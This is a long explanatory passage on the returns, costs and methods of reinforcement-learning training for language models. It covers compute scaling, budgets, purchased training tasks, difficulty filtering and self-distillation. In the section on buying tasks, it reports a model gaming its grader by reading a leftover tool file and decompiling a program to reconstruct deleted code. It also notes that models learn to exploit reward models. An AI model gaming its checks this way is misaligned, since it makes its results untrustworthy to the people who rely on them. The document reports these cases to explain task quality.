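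The curve also predicts scores only on held-back problems like those in training. AIME scores generally rose with those scores, but runs with small batches stopped improving on outside tests while their held-back scores were still rising. And the method requires a stable run. In these experiments, DeepSeek's group-scoring recipe broke down after about 6,000 GPU-hours, as more and more answers hit the length limit, and no curve fitted beforehand would have predicted the breakdown.

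The code score is another reason not to apply one slope to everything a model can do, as Ord's estimate for a GPT-sized step does with a slope from competition maths. In the run that trained on maths and code together, compute had to grow about 9-fold to take the maths score from 10% to 90% of its gain, and 56-fold to do the same for code. That is a sixfold difference between two similar subjects, with the same model, recipe and compute.

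### Newer results from Microsoft and Google DeepMind

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, a technical report from June 2026, gives the published RL curves for a much larger model. The model has about a trillion parameters and uses 35 billion of them for each token. Microsoft started RL from a model that had seen no worked examples of long reasoning, so the model had to learn this by trial and error. Microsoft trained separate versions for science and maths, for software and tool use, and for helpfulness and safety, then combined them.

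Microsoft describes the improvement as log-linear over many thousands of updates, meaning that each doubling of training added roughly the same number of points. The curves cover the 2025 AIME, SWE-bench Verified (a set of real software faults) and a hard set of programming problems. The finished model scored 97.0% on the 2025 AIME and 52.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder software test.

Microsoft's science and maths curve combines several runs on more than one model, so its long climb doesn't necessarily contradict the S-curve. When training collapsed, or when a better pretrained model became available, the team collected about a million successful solutions from the RL so far, trained a fresh model to imitate them, and continued from there. It also raised the limit on answer length in stages, from 8,000 tokens to 128,000, and had over 5 million science and maths problems to train on, compared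 with about 53,000 for ScaleRL.

In Khatri and colleagues' results, a better starting model and a higher length limit both raise the performance ceiling. Microsoft's long climb is therefore as expected if a developer moves from one S-curve to the next. It is good evidence that a company can keep RL productive for much longer than a single fixed recipe would allow, but weaker evidence of how much extra compute would have helped without the other changes.

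The number of updates is also a poor measure of the compute used. Answers of up to 128,000 tokens can take 16 times as much compute as answers of up to 8,000, so later updates use more compute than early ones. A line that is straight when plotted against the logarithm of the number of updates would become flatter if plotted against the logarithm of compute.

*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, October 2026) reported a cleaner relationship in a much simpler setting. The Google DeepMind team trained agents from scratch to play two video games with randomly generated levels, Starpilot and Craftax. The agents' average scores did not follow a smooth enough trend to extrapolate, because game points don't rise evenly as an agent learns. The team therefore ranked the agents with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, by comparing pairs of agents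 on a fixed set of levels and counting how often each did better.

Each tenfold increase in training compute raised the best achievable rating by about 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax. With a gap of that size, the stronger agent does better on roughly four levels in five. The trend held at up to 100 times the compute used to fit it, a much longer extrapolation than in the ScaleRL forecasts.

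The largest of these runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, at least 2,000 times less than the RL for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and the agents had no pretraining, so the slope doesn't carry over to language models. The contrast between Elo ratings and pass rates probably does, because an Elo rating has no upper limit, whereas a pass rate on a fixed set of problems has to flatten as it approaches 100%. Some of the flattening in language models' scores may therefore come from tests that have become too easy. Even so, Zheng and colleagues argue against expecting scaling laws in every RL environment. In Craftax, the best model size sometimes fell as compute increased, which the smooth overall trend concealed.

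### Does low information yield explain the slope?

Ord's November paper links the poor returns to the shortage of information, since RL receives less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining. A commenter whom Ord addressed as Jacob pointed out that such a shortage should not affect the slope. He was probably Jacob Hilton, who shared a paper on the forum LessWrong in 2023 about how task length affects scaling laws.

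Suppose that pretraining with compute C produces a score of f(log₁₀ C), and that RL always needs 10,000 times as much compute to learn the same amount. The score from RL is then

f(log₁₀(C / 10,000)) = f(log₁₀ C − 4).

This is the same curve moved four units to the right. RL needs much more compute to reach any given score, but from there, another tenfold increase in compute raises the score exactly as much as it does in pretraining. RL's curve would be flatter only if its disadvantage grew as training continued.

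The ScaleRL formula separates the two effects, because C_mid moves the curve sideways and B changes its steepness. When Khatri and colleagues allowed answers of up to 32,000 tokens, C_mid became 4.4 times as large, but B fell only from 1.92 to 1.89. Longer episodes shifted the curve but barely flattened it, as Jacob's argument implies for a penalty that stays the same throughout a run.

Jacob suggested several reasons why the disadvantage might grow. One is that episodes become less informative as the pass rate approaches 100%. That can't explain much of the o1 chart, where scores ran from 33% to 66%. If the training tasks had similar pass rates, each episode could provide about 0.92 bits at both ends of that range and a full bit in the middle. This problem also may not be worse for RL than for pretraining, where the text becomes more predictable too.

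Another possible reason is overfitting. As a model practises the same problems repeatedly, less of what it learns helps on a separate test. Developers can reduce overfitting by using more and better problems. Jacob argued that they had little reason to do so while RL compute was cheap, but that they will also spend more on problems as compute costs rise, which should improve the slope. Microsoft's collection of 5 million problems is at least consistent with this prediction.

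The remaining reason is that episodes get longer as training continues, which Jacob thought clearly counted against RL. Overall, he guessed that a gain requiring X times as much pretraining compute would require between X^1.5 and X^2 times as much RL compute, while Ord's estimates imply X^3. A GPT-sized step, which takes 100 times the pretraining compute, would then take 1,000 to 10,000 times the RL compute instead of 1,000,000 times.

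Ord accepted the objection, agreeing that low information yield didn't have quite the right form to explain a poor slope. He said he had meant to draw a loose connection between two large effects, then proposed that lengthening episodes might fix part of the explanation.

### What happens when episodes get longer

Suppose that every update uses the same number of episodes, and that their average length at the nth update is proportional to n^k. The length stays constant if k is 0 and grows linearly if k is 1, in which case episodes are twice as long at update 2,000 as at update 1,000.

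The compute for one update is proportional to the number of tokens, and therefore also to n^k. Adding up all the updates so far gives a total compute of

C ∝ 1^k + 2^k + … + n^k ≈ n^(k+1) / (k + 1).

Turning this round, the number of updates that a given amount of compute pays for is proportional to C^(1/(k+1)). Taking logarithms,

log n = log C / (k + 1) + a constant.

If the model's score rises by b for each unit of log n, it rises by only b / (k + 1) for each unit of log C. The slope halves when k is 1, because 100 times the compute allows only ten times as many updates, and it falls to a third when k is 2.

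Ord's example was DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek's chart shows its answers growing from about 500 to about 9,000 tokens over 8,000 training steps. Each step was one update using 512 episodes, so the answers grew by about one token per update, over roughly 4 million episodes. Ord mistakenly described the steps as episodes, which would mean about one extra token per episode. The mistake doesn't affect the derivation. Because every update used the same number of episodes, length grew linearly with both updates and episodes, and k is still about 1.

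The halving applies only later in training, because the answers started at 500 tokens instead of zero. If length was 500 + 1.06n tokens after n updates, the slope on log compute was smaller than the slope on log updates by a factor of 1.1 after 100 updates, 1.5 after 1,000 and 1.9 after 8,000. The last 4,000 of those 8,000 updates used about 72% of the compute.

Growth like this could explain why a tenfold increase in RL compute raised capability half as much as a tenfold increase in inference compute in the o1 chart, if tenfold increases in inference and pretraining compute raise capability equally. Ord noted that this assumption conflicts with his own estimate that inference compute raises it less. On that estimate, the slope for RL is a third of the slope for pretraining, and length alone could explain it only if k were 2. Episodes would then have to become 100 times longer every time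 the number of updates grew tenfold, much faster than DeepSeek's did.

The explanation also may not apply to o1. OpenAI has not published how its episodes lengthened during training, and the derivation assumes that the score rises with the logarithm of the number of updates and that an update on long episodes improves the model no more than one on short episodes. The formula also omits a benefit of longer answers. DeepSeek's model solved more problems partly because it reasoned for longer, so the added length that made each update take more compute also produced some of the improvement.

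Longer answers can't be the only cause of diminishing returns. In most of the ScaleRL experiments, Khatri and colleagues limited the model's reasoning to about 12,000 tokens, and its scores still levelled off. A model trained on a fixed set of problems eventually learns most of what it can from them, however short its answers are.

Jacob saw in the derivation a possible remedy, which is to control episode length, although developers have less reason to do this when they are short of problems rather than compute. Limiting length also lowers the ceiling, since allowing longer reasoning raised ScaleRL's ceiling from 0.610 to 0.645. Microsoft's approach avoids some of that loss by keeping answers short while the model is weak and raising the limit as it improves. This saves a good deal of compute early on, but later updates then use relatively more, so the returns will appear to fall faster towards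 the end of training.

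## What it costs a lab when reinforcement learning outgrows pretraining

Low returns to RL compute hardly matter to a developer while RL is a small part of the training cost. Once RL is the largest part, increasing it tenfold raises the total cost nearly tenfold. In the table, pretraining compute is one unit, and RL compute increases tenfold with each row.

| RL compute (pretraining = 1) | Total training compute | Growth in the total since the previous row |
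|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

Ord uses the first two rows to illustrate OpenAI's step from o1 to o3, where ten times the RL added only 9% to total training compute. In November 2025, he estimated that developers had multiplied RL compute by about 1,000,000 while at most doubling the total. Another millionfold increase in RL would multiply the total by nearly as much. He thought another 10 or 100 times the RL might still bring a jump or two in reasoning ability, but that after that, developers could no longer scale up RL with little effect on total compute.

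The cost in dollars grows faster than the table suggests, because chips do fewer operations per hour in RL than in pretraining. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume ranges for chip efficiency. At the midpoints of those ranges, an operation in RL costs about twice as much as one in pretraining. One unit of each would then cost 3 units of money instead of 2, and increasing RL to ten units would multiply the total cost by 7.

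The run that produces a released model is only a small part of what a lab spends on research. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with about 10% going to the final training runs of released models. The shares were 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, two Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public. The rest went to work such as running experiments, generating synthetic data and training models that the companies never released.

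Suppose a lab spends $10 of every $100 of its R&D compute budget on final runs, split evenly between pretraining and RL. Increasing RL tenfold raises the $10 to $55 and the whole budget by 45%. A second tenfold increase raises the $55 to $505 and makes the whole budget about four times as large. These figures assume that spending on experiments stays the same, which is optimistic. The ScaleRL curves predicted results only two or three times beyond the compute used to fit them, so a lab planning a much larger run would probably want larger trials first.

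### Where developers stand

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose RL used 1 or 2% as much compute as its pretraining, belongs near the top of the table. Half a year later, xAI claimed in *Grok 4* (2025) to have run RL "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, which would put it in the third row. Palazzolo reports in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that xAI used ten times as much compute for Grok 4's RL as for Grok 3's. If Grok 4's RL used about as much compute as its pretraining, and pretraining compute was the same for both models, xAI's total training compute rose from 1.1 units to 2.

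According to R&D World, xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba said at the launch that the cluster allowed ten times as much RL compute as any rival model had used. Claims about competitors' compute at a launch event are unlikely to be careful estimates. Still, four months later, Ord also believed that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached equal amounts of RL and pretraining, although he thought they were probably close.

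Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If half of that was RL, it used 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 4,000 to 12,000 times as much as DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. But xAI did not define "pretraining scale" in its announcement. If the company was comparing GPU-hours, the RL involved fewer operations than the pretraining.

Cursor passed one unit with Composer 1.5, which used 20 times as much RL as Composer 1 on the same pretrained model. If RL made up nearly all of the post-training, Composer 1 had used at least 0.05 units. However, costs are unusual for a company that starts from someone else's model. Cursor built Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, whose parameters had been published by the Chinese developer Moonshot, so Moonshot had already paid for most of the pretraining. A company in that position has little use for its compute except further training, and it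 bears the full cost of every tenfold increase in that training from the start.

Even so, Cursor announced in *Introducing Composer 2.5* that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, pretraining included, using ten times as much total compute.

Anthropic has made statements about the size of its training runs, but not about how it divides them between pretraining and RL. Sam McCandlish, its chief architect, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the year's Claude models had each used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many far less. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported this in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The disclosure covers models that advanced the frontier, so Anthropic advanced it with less than a fifth of Grok 4's compute. A run of that size could still be mostly RL if its pretraining was small.

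The SemiAnalysis estimates for Anthropic and OpenAI imply nearly eight times as much RL as pretraining by the end of 2026. The estimates cover everything the companies run, including experiments and repeated RL on the same base model, so they don't show that any single released model was trained at that ratio. They are consistent with Kaplan's view, as 机器之心 describes it, that compute is still perhaps the most important resource in AI research because experiments, synthetic data and RL all need so much of it.

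Anthropic has also begun to publish how it allocates compute. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes compute allocation as one of three measures outsiders could follow. EconoTimes reports that the company estimated safety work at about 6% of its AI R&D compute for one week in July 2026, but that figure doesn't show how compute was split between pretraining and RL.

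Outsiders can't work out the balance because labs don't publish the necessary figures. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their largest systems. METR had inside access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

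### Could RL alone deliver another GPT-sized step?

Ord argues that labs cannot scale RL compute far enough to produce an improvement as large as the step from one GPT generation to the next. If that takes 1,000,000 times the RL compute, a company in xAI's position would have to replace every GPU in its data centre with five new data centres of the same size. Training the model would use as much electricity as the world generates in five years.

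Ord rounds slightly here. If RL and pretraining start equal, multiplying RL by 1,000,000 takes the total from 2 units to 1,000,001, which is 500,000 times as much. The rounding makes no practical difference. The factor of 1,000,000 matters far more, and it comes from the slope of OpenAI's charts, which is uncertain. The table shows how the conclusion changes if the factor is lower, as Jacob's guess or a steeper slope would imply. The last column assumes that training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, Epoch AI's estimate for leading language models since 2020.

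| RL increase needed for a GPT-sized step | Increase in total training compute, starting from equal shares | Time at fivefold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 500 times | 3.9 years |
| 10,000 times | 5,000 times | 5.3 years |
| 1,000,000 times | 500,000 times | 8.2 years |

The same step through pretraining, at 100 times the compute, would multiply the total by about 50 and take 2.4 years.

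If a training run costs $1 billion, 500 times that is $500 billion, an extraordinary sum, though falling chip prices would reduce it over four years. A factor of 500,000 brings the cost to $500 trillion, about four times what the world economy produces in a year. Ord's conclusion therefore holds if his factor is roughly right, but is doubtful if the true factor is nearer 1,000.

Compute budgets are still growing quickly. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's compute spending is tripling each year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's case that a shortage of money is unlikely to be the first thing to stop this growth.

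The supply of chips may slow this growth sooner. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 10 to 15% of the world's AI compute, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half. Their compute can grow faster than the world's supply if they take a larger share of it, but only until they have most of it. That could happen within a few years, about when a developer following the first row of the table would need the last and largest increases.

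Ord's calculation also assumes that training methods stay the same. xAI reports that it made Grok 4's training six times as compute-efficient, a larger gain than the 5.5-fold increase in total compute from raising RL from one unit to ten. According to 机器之心, Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms, and thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in one run. If he is right, the infeasibility estimate shows what more compute would achieve with the methods of 2025, but is much less useful for predicting how capable the next models will be.

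### Dividing a fixed budget

Weak returns don't imply that a developer should stop spending on RL. Suppose a model's score rises by a for every tenfold increase in pretraining compute P, and by b for every tenfold increase in RL compute R:

score = a log₁₀ P + b log₁₀ R, with P + R = T,

where T is the total budget. At the best split, moving a little compute from one stage to the other gains nothing, which happens when a/P = b/R. Solving for the share that goes to RL gives

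R / T = b / (a + b).

Ord estimates that scaling RL compute 1,000,000 times improves a model as much as scaling pretraining compute 100 times. Six tenfold increases in RL therefore match two in pretraining, so the gain from each tenfold increase in RL (b) is a third of the gain from one in pretraining (a), and RL should get 25% of the budget. If 1,000 times the RL compute were enough to match 100 times the pretraining, b would be two thirds of a and RL's share would be 40%. The best share doesn't depend on the size of the budget.

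By this reasoning, RL should outgrow pretraining only if a tenfold increase in RL is worth more than a tenfold increase in pretraining. Yet RL has already outgrown pretraining at Cursor, and SemiAnalysis estimates that it has at the largest labs too.

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI compute on the forum LessWrong, offered an explanation in reply to Ord. In the formula, both kinds of training raise the same score, but some skills can't be learned from existing text. Nesov imagines a budget of 10²⁸ FLOP where, for skills that either stage can teach, the best share for RL would be 5%. A lab might still use 70% of the compute for RL, because the skills that only RL can teach matter more than slight improvements in the others. Every new training environment adds another such skill, so this part of the budget keeps growing.

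Nesov also expects natural text to run short once pretraining reaches about 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP, whereas RL could keep using more compute. Under either argument, a developer may put most of its budget into RL because pretraining no longer offers a better use for the money, so a large share for RL doesn't show that its returns are good.

Some evidence from OpenAI's models suggests that pretraining and RL teach different things. 机器之心 gives the models' pretraining losses alongside their scores on Anthropic's index of capabilities. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than GPT-4o (0.876 against 0.904) and scored 137 against 127. o3 had almost the same loss as GPT-4o, at 0.902, but scored 149. So the gain from RL and the longer reasoning it allows was about twice the gain from better pretraining. The comparison leaves out how much compute each improvement took, which a developer would need to know to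 choose between them.

The stages also depend on each other, which the formula ignores. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush describes how lowering the pretraining loss improved the model's performance after RL. Khatri and colleagues likewise got their highest ceiling from a larger base model. A developer that cuts pretraining to pay for more RL will therefore get less from each episode. But a larger base model also makes each episode more expensive, so doubling the parameters in use halves the number of episodes a given RL budget covers.

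### Paying for longer reasoning

A developer pays for training once and can spread that cost over all its users, but it pays to answer every query, however many users it has. Claude 3.7 Sonnet used about 30 times as many tokens as its predecessor. If most of the benefit of RL comes from longer reasoning, as Ord argues, the gain in capability adds perhaps 1% to the cost of training and multiplies the cost of use by 30. That is likely to be worth paying for on a difficult programming job and unlikely to be for a casual question.

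Ord adds that leading developers already spend more on running their models than on training them. Epoch AI's figures for Anthropic in 2025 partly support this. The company spent more on R&D compute (about $4.1 billion) than on inference compute (about $2.7 billion). But if its final training runs took 10 to 23% of R&D compute, as at the three companies Denain and Wu studied, they cost $0.4 to $0.9 billion, at most about a third of what it spent on inference.

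High inference compute can also be a reason to do more RL. By Ord's rule, ten times the RL compute improves a model about as much as three times the tokens per answer. Suppose RL currently takes R units of compute, and answering all of the model's queries over its lifetime takes D. Ten times the RL adds 9R, while three times the tokens adds 2D, so more RL takes less compute whenever D is greater than 4.5R.

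When RL takes 0.1 units, the threshold is 0.45 units of inference, which any popular model would exceed. The threshold rises to 4.5 when RL takes one unit and 45 when it takes ten. Anthropic's inference would have come to between 6 and 13 units, based on rough figures and assuming equal spending on pretraining and RL. One more tenfold increase in RL would therefore be worthwhile, but the one after that would not. This estimate uses a share taken from other companies and adds up several models, so it indicates only that the limit is probably not far off for a company of that size. A company with many more users could scale RL further.

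Epoch AI replied to Ord that inference costs fall too quickly to remain a burden. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Each of its tokens cost more, so the overall cost fell only by a factor of three in eight months, or about five a year. In February 2026, Epoch AI estimated that costs generally fall by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. At the upper rate, a task that cost $50,000 when a model first managed it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after that.

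Costs are falling for several reasons. Developers train small models to imitate the reasoning of large ones, teach models to reason more briefly, and write software that generates tokens more efficiently, while each generation of chips lowers the price of an operation. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, from September 2026, Epoch AI raised its estimate of the fall in cost to about 13-fold a year. That rate would offset a 30-fold increase in cost in 16 months, compared with just over two years at a five-fold annual fall.

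These rates may overstate the savings on real work. Epoch AI itself warns that small models trained to imitate large ones do especially well on benchmarks and tend to be more brittle elsewhere. A model below a certain size probably also can't handle general tasks, however good its training.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Epoch AI measures the cost of an ability that models already have, while Ord is concerned with the cost of the newest abilities. Customers who can wait a year or two get today's best performance cheaply, but those who always want the most capable model keep paying the launch price, which can rise if each new model reasons for longer on harder tasks. Even then, as the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt has pointed out, the price should be compared with what a person would charge for the same work.

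Spending on compute keeps rising because use is growing faster than costs fall, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). RL still benefits directly from some of the savings, because generating episodes takes up most of its running time. Faster chips and better software make those episodes cheaper. Training smaller models to imitate larger ones doesn't lower this cost, because a lab has to generate episodes with the model it is training.

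### Buying tasks to train on

Labs that use more compute for RL also need more environments and tasks to train their models on. An RL environment is the setting in which a model acts, such as a collection of code or a working copy of a shopping website. Each task in it consists of an instruction and a grader, usually a program that scores the attempt. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI labs and their suppliers for Epoch AI's newsletter and found that environments and tasks had become a substantial market.

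Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, though a few especially complex software tasks cost $20,000. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, while a faithful copy of a complicated product such as Slack can cost around $300,000. Suppliers often sell the same material to several labs and charge four or five times as much for exclusive use.

Mechanize, which builds RL environments, estimates that labs spend about $2,400 on compute for each task during RL. At the usual prices, buying the tasks adds 8 to 83% to that cost. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. If all of that went to individual tasks, it would buy 500,000 to 5 million of them, and training on them would take $1.2 billion to $12 billion of compute. Barber and Denain compare this with OpenAI's projected R&D compute spending of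 about $19 billion for 2026, and conclude that compute remains by far the larger expense.

The suppliers include specialised start-ups and older data companies, such as Mercor and Surge, that used to sell mainly examples written or labelled by people. Labs also have their own teams, which saves them the suppliers' margins and keeps their training plans secret. Investors are still funding newcomers. Bespoke Labs raised $40 million (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*), and Plato, which simulates whole jobs, raised $16 million (Stanciuc, 2026, *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*). Much of the growth is in office work, such as filing expense reports or updating customer records, because maths tasks are easy to make but, according to one founder, do less to improve other abilities.

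A lab that increases RL compute tenfold without buying new tasks has to use each existing task ten times as much. Reuse soon stops helping. In the ScaleRL runs, scores levelled off after many passes over the same problems. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees would drop a task when its pass rate reached about 70%, and several wanted new tasks to have a pass rate of at least 2 or 3%. A task is therefore useful for only a limited time, and a stronger model needs harder ones.

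Cursor ran into this problem while training Composer 2.5, when the model began to solve most of its training problems. The company selected and created harder tasks as the run went on, and used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as it had for Composer 2. In one method, an AI agent removes a feature from a working program, and the model must rebuild it so that the program's original tests pass. Cursor also uses earlier versions of its model to set up environments. Tasks made this way should cost far less than $200 each, so the price of hand-made tasks may not limit RL for long in programming, where tests already exist.

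But cheap tasks can be faulty, and training on faulty tasks wastes compute. In one of Cursor's synthetic tasks, the model found a leftover file from a type-checking tool and used it to work out what the deleted code had looked like. In another, it decompiled a program to recover the missing part. The grader would have marked both attempts as successes, and training on them rewards searching for leftovers instead of programming skill. Barber and Denain's interviewees said the most important quality in a task was resistance to such tricks, which one founder said took "many many iterations" to achieve. Several said quality control was the main obstacle to expansion. Finding experts to write tasks was easier than managing them and checking their work, including whether they had asked a language model to do it.

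## Ways to get more information from each hour

An RL episode graded only pass or fail yields at most one bit of information, and often much less, even if it is thousands of tokens long. Developers can get closer to a full bit by choosing tasks carefully and starting from a better-prepared model, and they can get more than one bit by adding other kinds of feedback. Some of these methods save a lot of compute, but developers save the most when they can copy a model that has already been through RL.

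### Choosing tasks of the right difficulty

According to the entropy formula, an episode yields the most information when the pass rate is 50% and none when it is 0 or 100%. Many episodes in an ordinary run are at those extremes. In *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (2026), Qwen3 models made eight attempts at each of 256 problems per step. Only about 34% of the smallest model's attempts were on problems with both successes and failures, mostly because it often failed all eight attempts. The figure was 44 to 49% for larger models, which wasted more of their attempts on problems they solved every time.

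The simplest remedy is to leave groups with identical results out of the update. This adds no information, but it stops these groups from diluting the useful ones. It doesn't save the compute spent generating them, because the results are known only after the model has written its answers. Khatri and colleagues also permanently dropped any problem once the model's pass rate on it reached 90%, which saves the compute of generating more answers to it. Each change raised the estimated ceiling when tested alone, but within the finished recipe both mainly affected speed.

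A stricter filter keeps only problems near the middle. Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the distance between the starting model and the best model that training could reach on a task is at least

p(1 − p) / 2β²,

where p is the pass rate and β sets how strongly training penalises drift from the starting model. This minimum is largest at a pass rate of 0.5. At 0.1 it is about a third as large.

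Tests of the idea used two Qwen2.5 models, with a group of 16 attempts per problem. The program discarded any group whose pass rate fell outside the chosen range and generated new ones until the batch was full.

| Problems used in RL | 3-billion-parameter model, average of five maths tests | 7-billion-parameter model, same tests |
|---|---|---|
| None (before RL) | 20.2% | 37.3% |
| All | 26.3% | 39.6% |
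| Pass rate above 0 and below 1 | 27.3% | 39.9% |
| Pass rate between 0.3 and 0.7 | 30.1% | 41.8% |

The gain over ordinary RL was about four points on the smaller model and two on the larger. The paper's headline figure of 12 points compares the larger model's score on a single test with its score before RL. Dropping only the easy problems or only the hard ones did worse than no filter. Measuring difficulty once, before training, helped less than measuring it throughout, because problems become easier as the model learns.

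Training only on groups with pass rates of 0.4 to 0.6 overtook ordinary RL's best score in less than half the updates, but such a narrow range can lengthen training overall. Even for an ideal problem, with a true pass rate of 0.5, only 55% of groups of 16 attempts contain 7, 8 or 9 successes, and the filter discards the rest. A range of 0.3 to 0.7 keeps 92% of the groups from the same problem.

Some developers try to get mixed results from more problems instead of discarding groups with identical results. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025) describes doing this with a model of more than a hundred billion parameters. Making the model explore more widely cut the share of groups with identical results by 17%. After all the changes, about 5% of groups still had identical results.

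Filtering is less effective when successes are very rare. In *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026), filtering reduced the instability of training a 7-billion-parameter model on hard problems but did not eliminate it. Even perfect filtering can only double the information from a batch whose episodes average half a bit, while pretraining yields tens of thousands of times more information per token than reinforcement learning.

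### Training on similar text first

If the model fails almost everything, no choice of tasks will help much. Developers therefore often add a stage called mid-training, in which the model continues pretraining on text that resembles the coming tasks, such as code or worked solutions. Like earlier pretraining, this stage provides up to a few bits of information per token. It also helps RL indirectly by raising the pass rate. An increase from 0.001 to 0.1 raises the information in an episode about 40-fold, from 0.011 to 0.47 bits.

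Cursor's Composer 2 had such a stage. According to Rush, Cursor continued pretraining Kimi K2.5 on a code-heavy mix of text before starting large-scale RL. Cursor also tried three different amounts of this extra training on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen coding model, followed by identical RL runs, and found that a lower pretraining loss improves performance after RL.

Mid-training can also erase earlier skills. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, published in October 2025, describes training Qwen3-8B on the company's internal documents. The model's score on questions about the documents rose from 18% to 43%, but its score on an instruction-following test fell from 85% to 45%. When ordinary chat made up 30% of the training text, the instruction-following score fell only to 79%, but the model learned less about the documents.

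The method also requires suitable text. There is plenty for programming, but few people write down every step of a month-long project, including the mistakes and how they fixed them.

### Rewarding steps along the way

A reward for each correct step would help locate errors in an attempt. Usually a second neural network, called a process reward model, assigns these rewards. DeepSeek tried this for R1 and listed it among its unsuccessful experiments. DeepSeek found that general reasoning is hard to divide into well-defined steps, and that judging whether a step is correct is also hard, because automatic labels are unreliable and people can't label enough steps by hand. The model being trained also learns to exploit the reward model, so the developer has to keep retraining the reward model. DeepSeek concluded that process reward models were useful for ranking finished answers or guiding a search,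 but not worth the extra compute in large-scale RL.

The second model that DeepSeek's group scoring replaced, called a value function, predicts the final reward from an unfinished attempt. If the prediction drops sharply after a particular line, that line is probably a mistake. A developer could also use these predictions to stop hopeless attempts early. If half of all attempts were recognisable failures a fifth of the way through, stopping them there would save 40% of the tokens.

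DeepSeek has pointed out that such predictions are difficult for long reasoning, because the model may later revise or contradict what it wrote at the start. An attempt that looks hopeless after 2,000 tokens may recover, and a program that stopped such attempts would never reward the model for correcting itself.

DeepSeek has since become more willing to let a neural network judge attempts. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), on tasks without an automatic check, the model itself grades attempts against written criteria. RL trains the model's grading together with its answers, and DeepSeek needed only a small set of human labels. Each grade still applies to a whole attempt. The step-by-step signals that have worked best since R1 come from a different technique, which compares two sets of probabilities for the tokens the model has already written.

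### Learning from error messages and critiques

When a program fails its tests, ordinary RL gives the model only a reward of 0, but the model could also learn from the error message. The message might show that line 73 divided by zero, and which input caused it. At 3 bits per token, a 30-token message could carry up to 90 bits, although much of it may be irrelevant.

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use the message to score individual tokens. Distillation means training one model, the student, to match another, the teacher. Here both are the same model, but the teacher also sees the feedback. The student writes an attempt, and the teacher then reads it and calculates how probable each token would have been with the feedback in view. The score for a token is

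log [ P(token given task, feedback and text so far) / P(token given task and text so far) ].

In one example, the task is to write a function that returns all the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback is "Don't include n." The student has written a range that ends at n + 1. The teacher still assigns high probability to most of the code, but not to the part that makes the range include n, so only that part gets a strongly negative score. Group scoring would penalise the whole attempt equally. The method needs no extra generation because the teacher only processes the existing attempt, which is fast.

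An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained this way solved 48.8% of 131 competitive programming problems, compared with 41.2% when trained with an improved version of group scoring and 27.9% before training. It reached group scoring's final score with a quarter as many attempts. But the model seems to have practised on the same 131 problems, with half of the tests held back, so the result is weak evidence of how well it would solve new problems.

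Both the message and the token scores contributed. Averaging the token scores into a single score per attempt still worked better than group scoring, but not as well as keeping them separate. In another comparison, training reached 39.9% with only error messages, 42.6% with only the model's own successful solutions, and 48.3% with both.

Successful solutions can serve as feedback even when the environment returns only a grade. On science and tool-use problems held back for testing, self-distillation averaged 70.2% and group scoring 66.6%. The gain was largest in chemistry, but self-distillation did worse than group scoring in biology.

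Error messages also help before the first success, when pass-or-fail marks give the model nothing to learn from. On problems that the base model solved less than 3% of the time within 64 attempts, training on the error messages took about a third as many attempts to find solutions as repeated sampling did.

The method depends on the model's ability to identify its mistakes from the feedback. It helped larger models more, and did worse than group scoring on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. When the teacher's parameters changed at the same pace as the student's, training eventually broke down, so the team froze the teacher or updated it slowly.

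Other versions give the teacher different information. In *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026), the teacher sees the correct answer. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026), the model reads feedback on its first attempt and writes a second, and training makes its first attempts more like the corrected ones.

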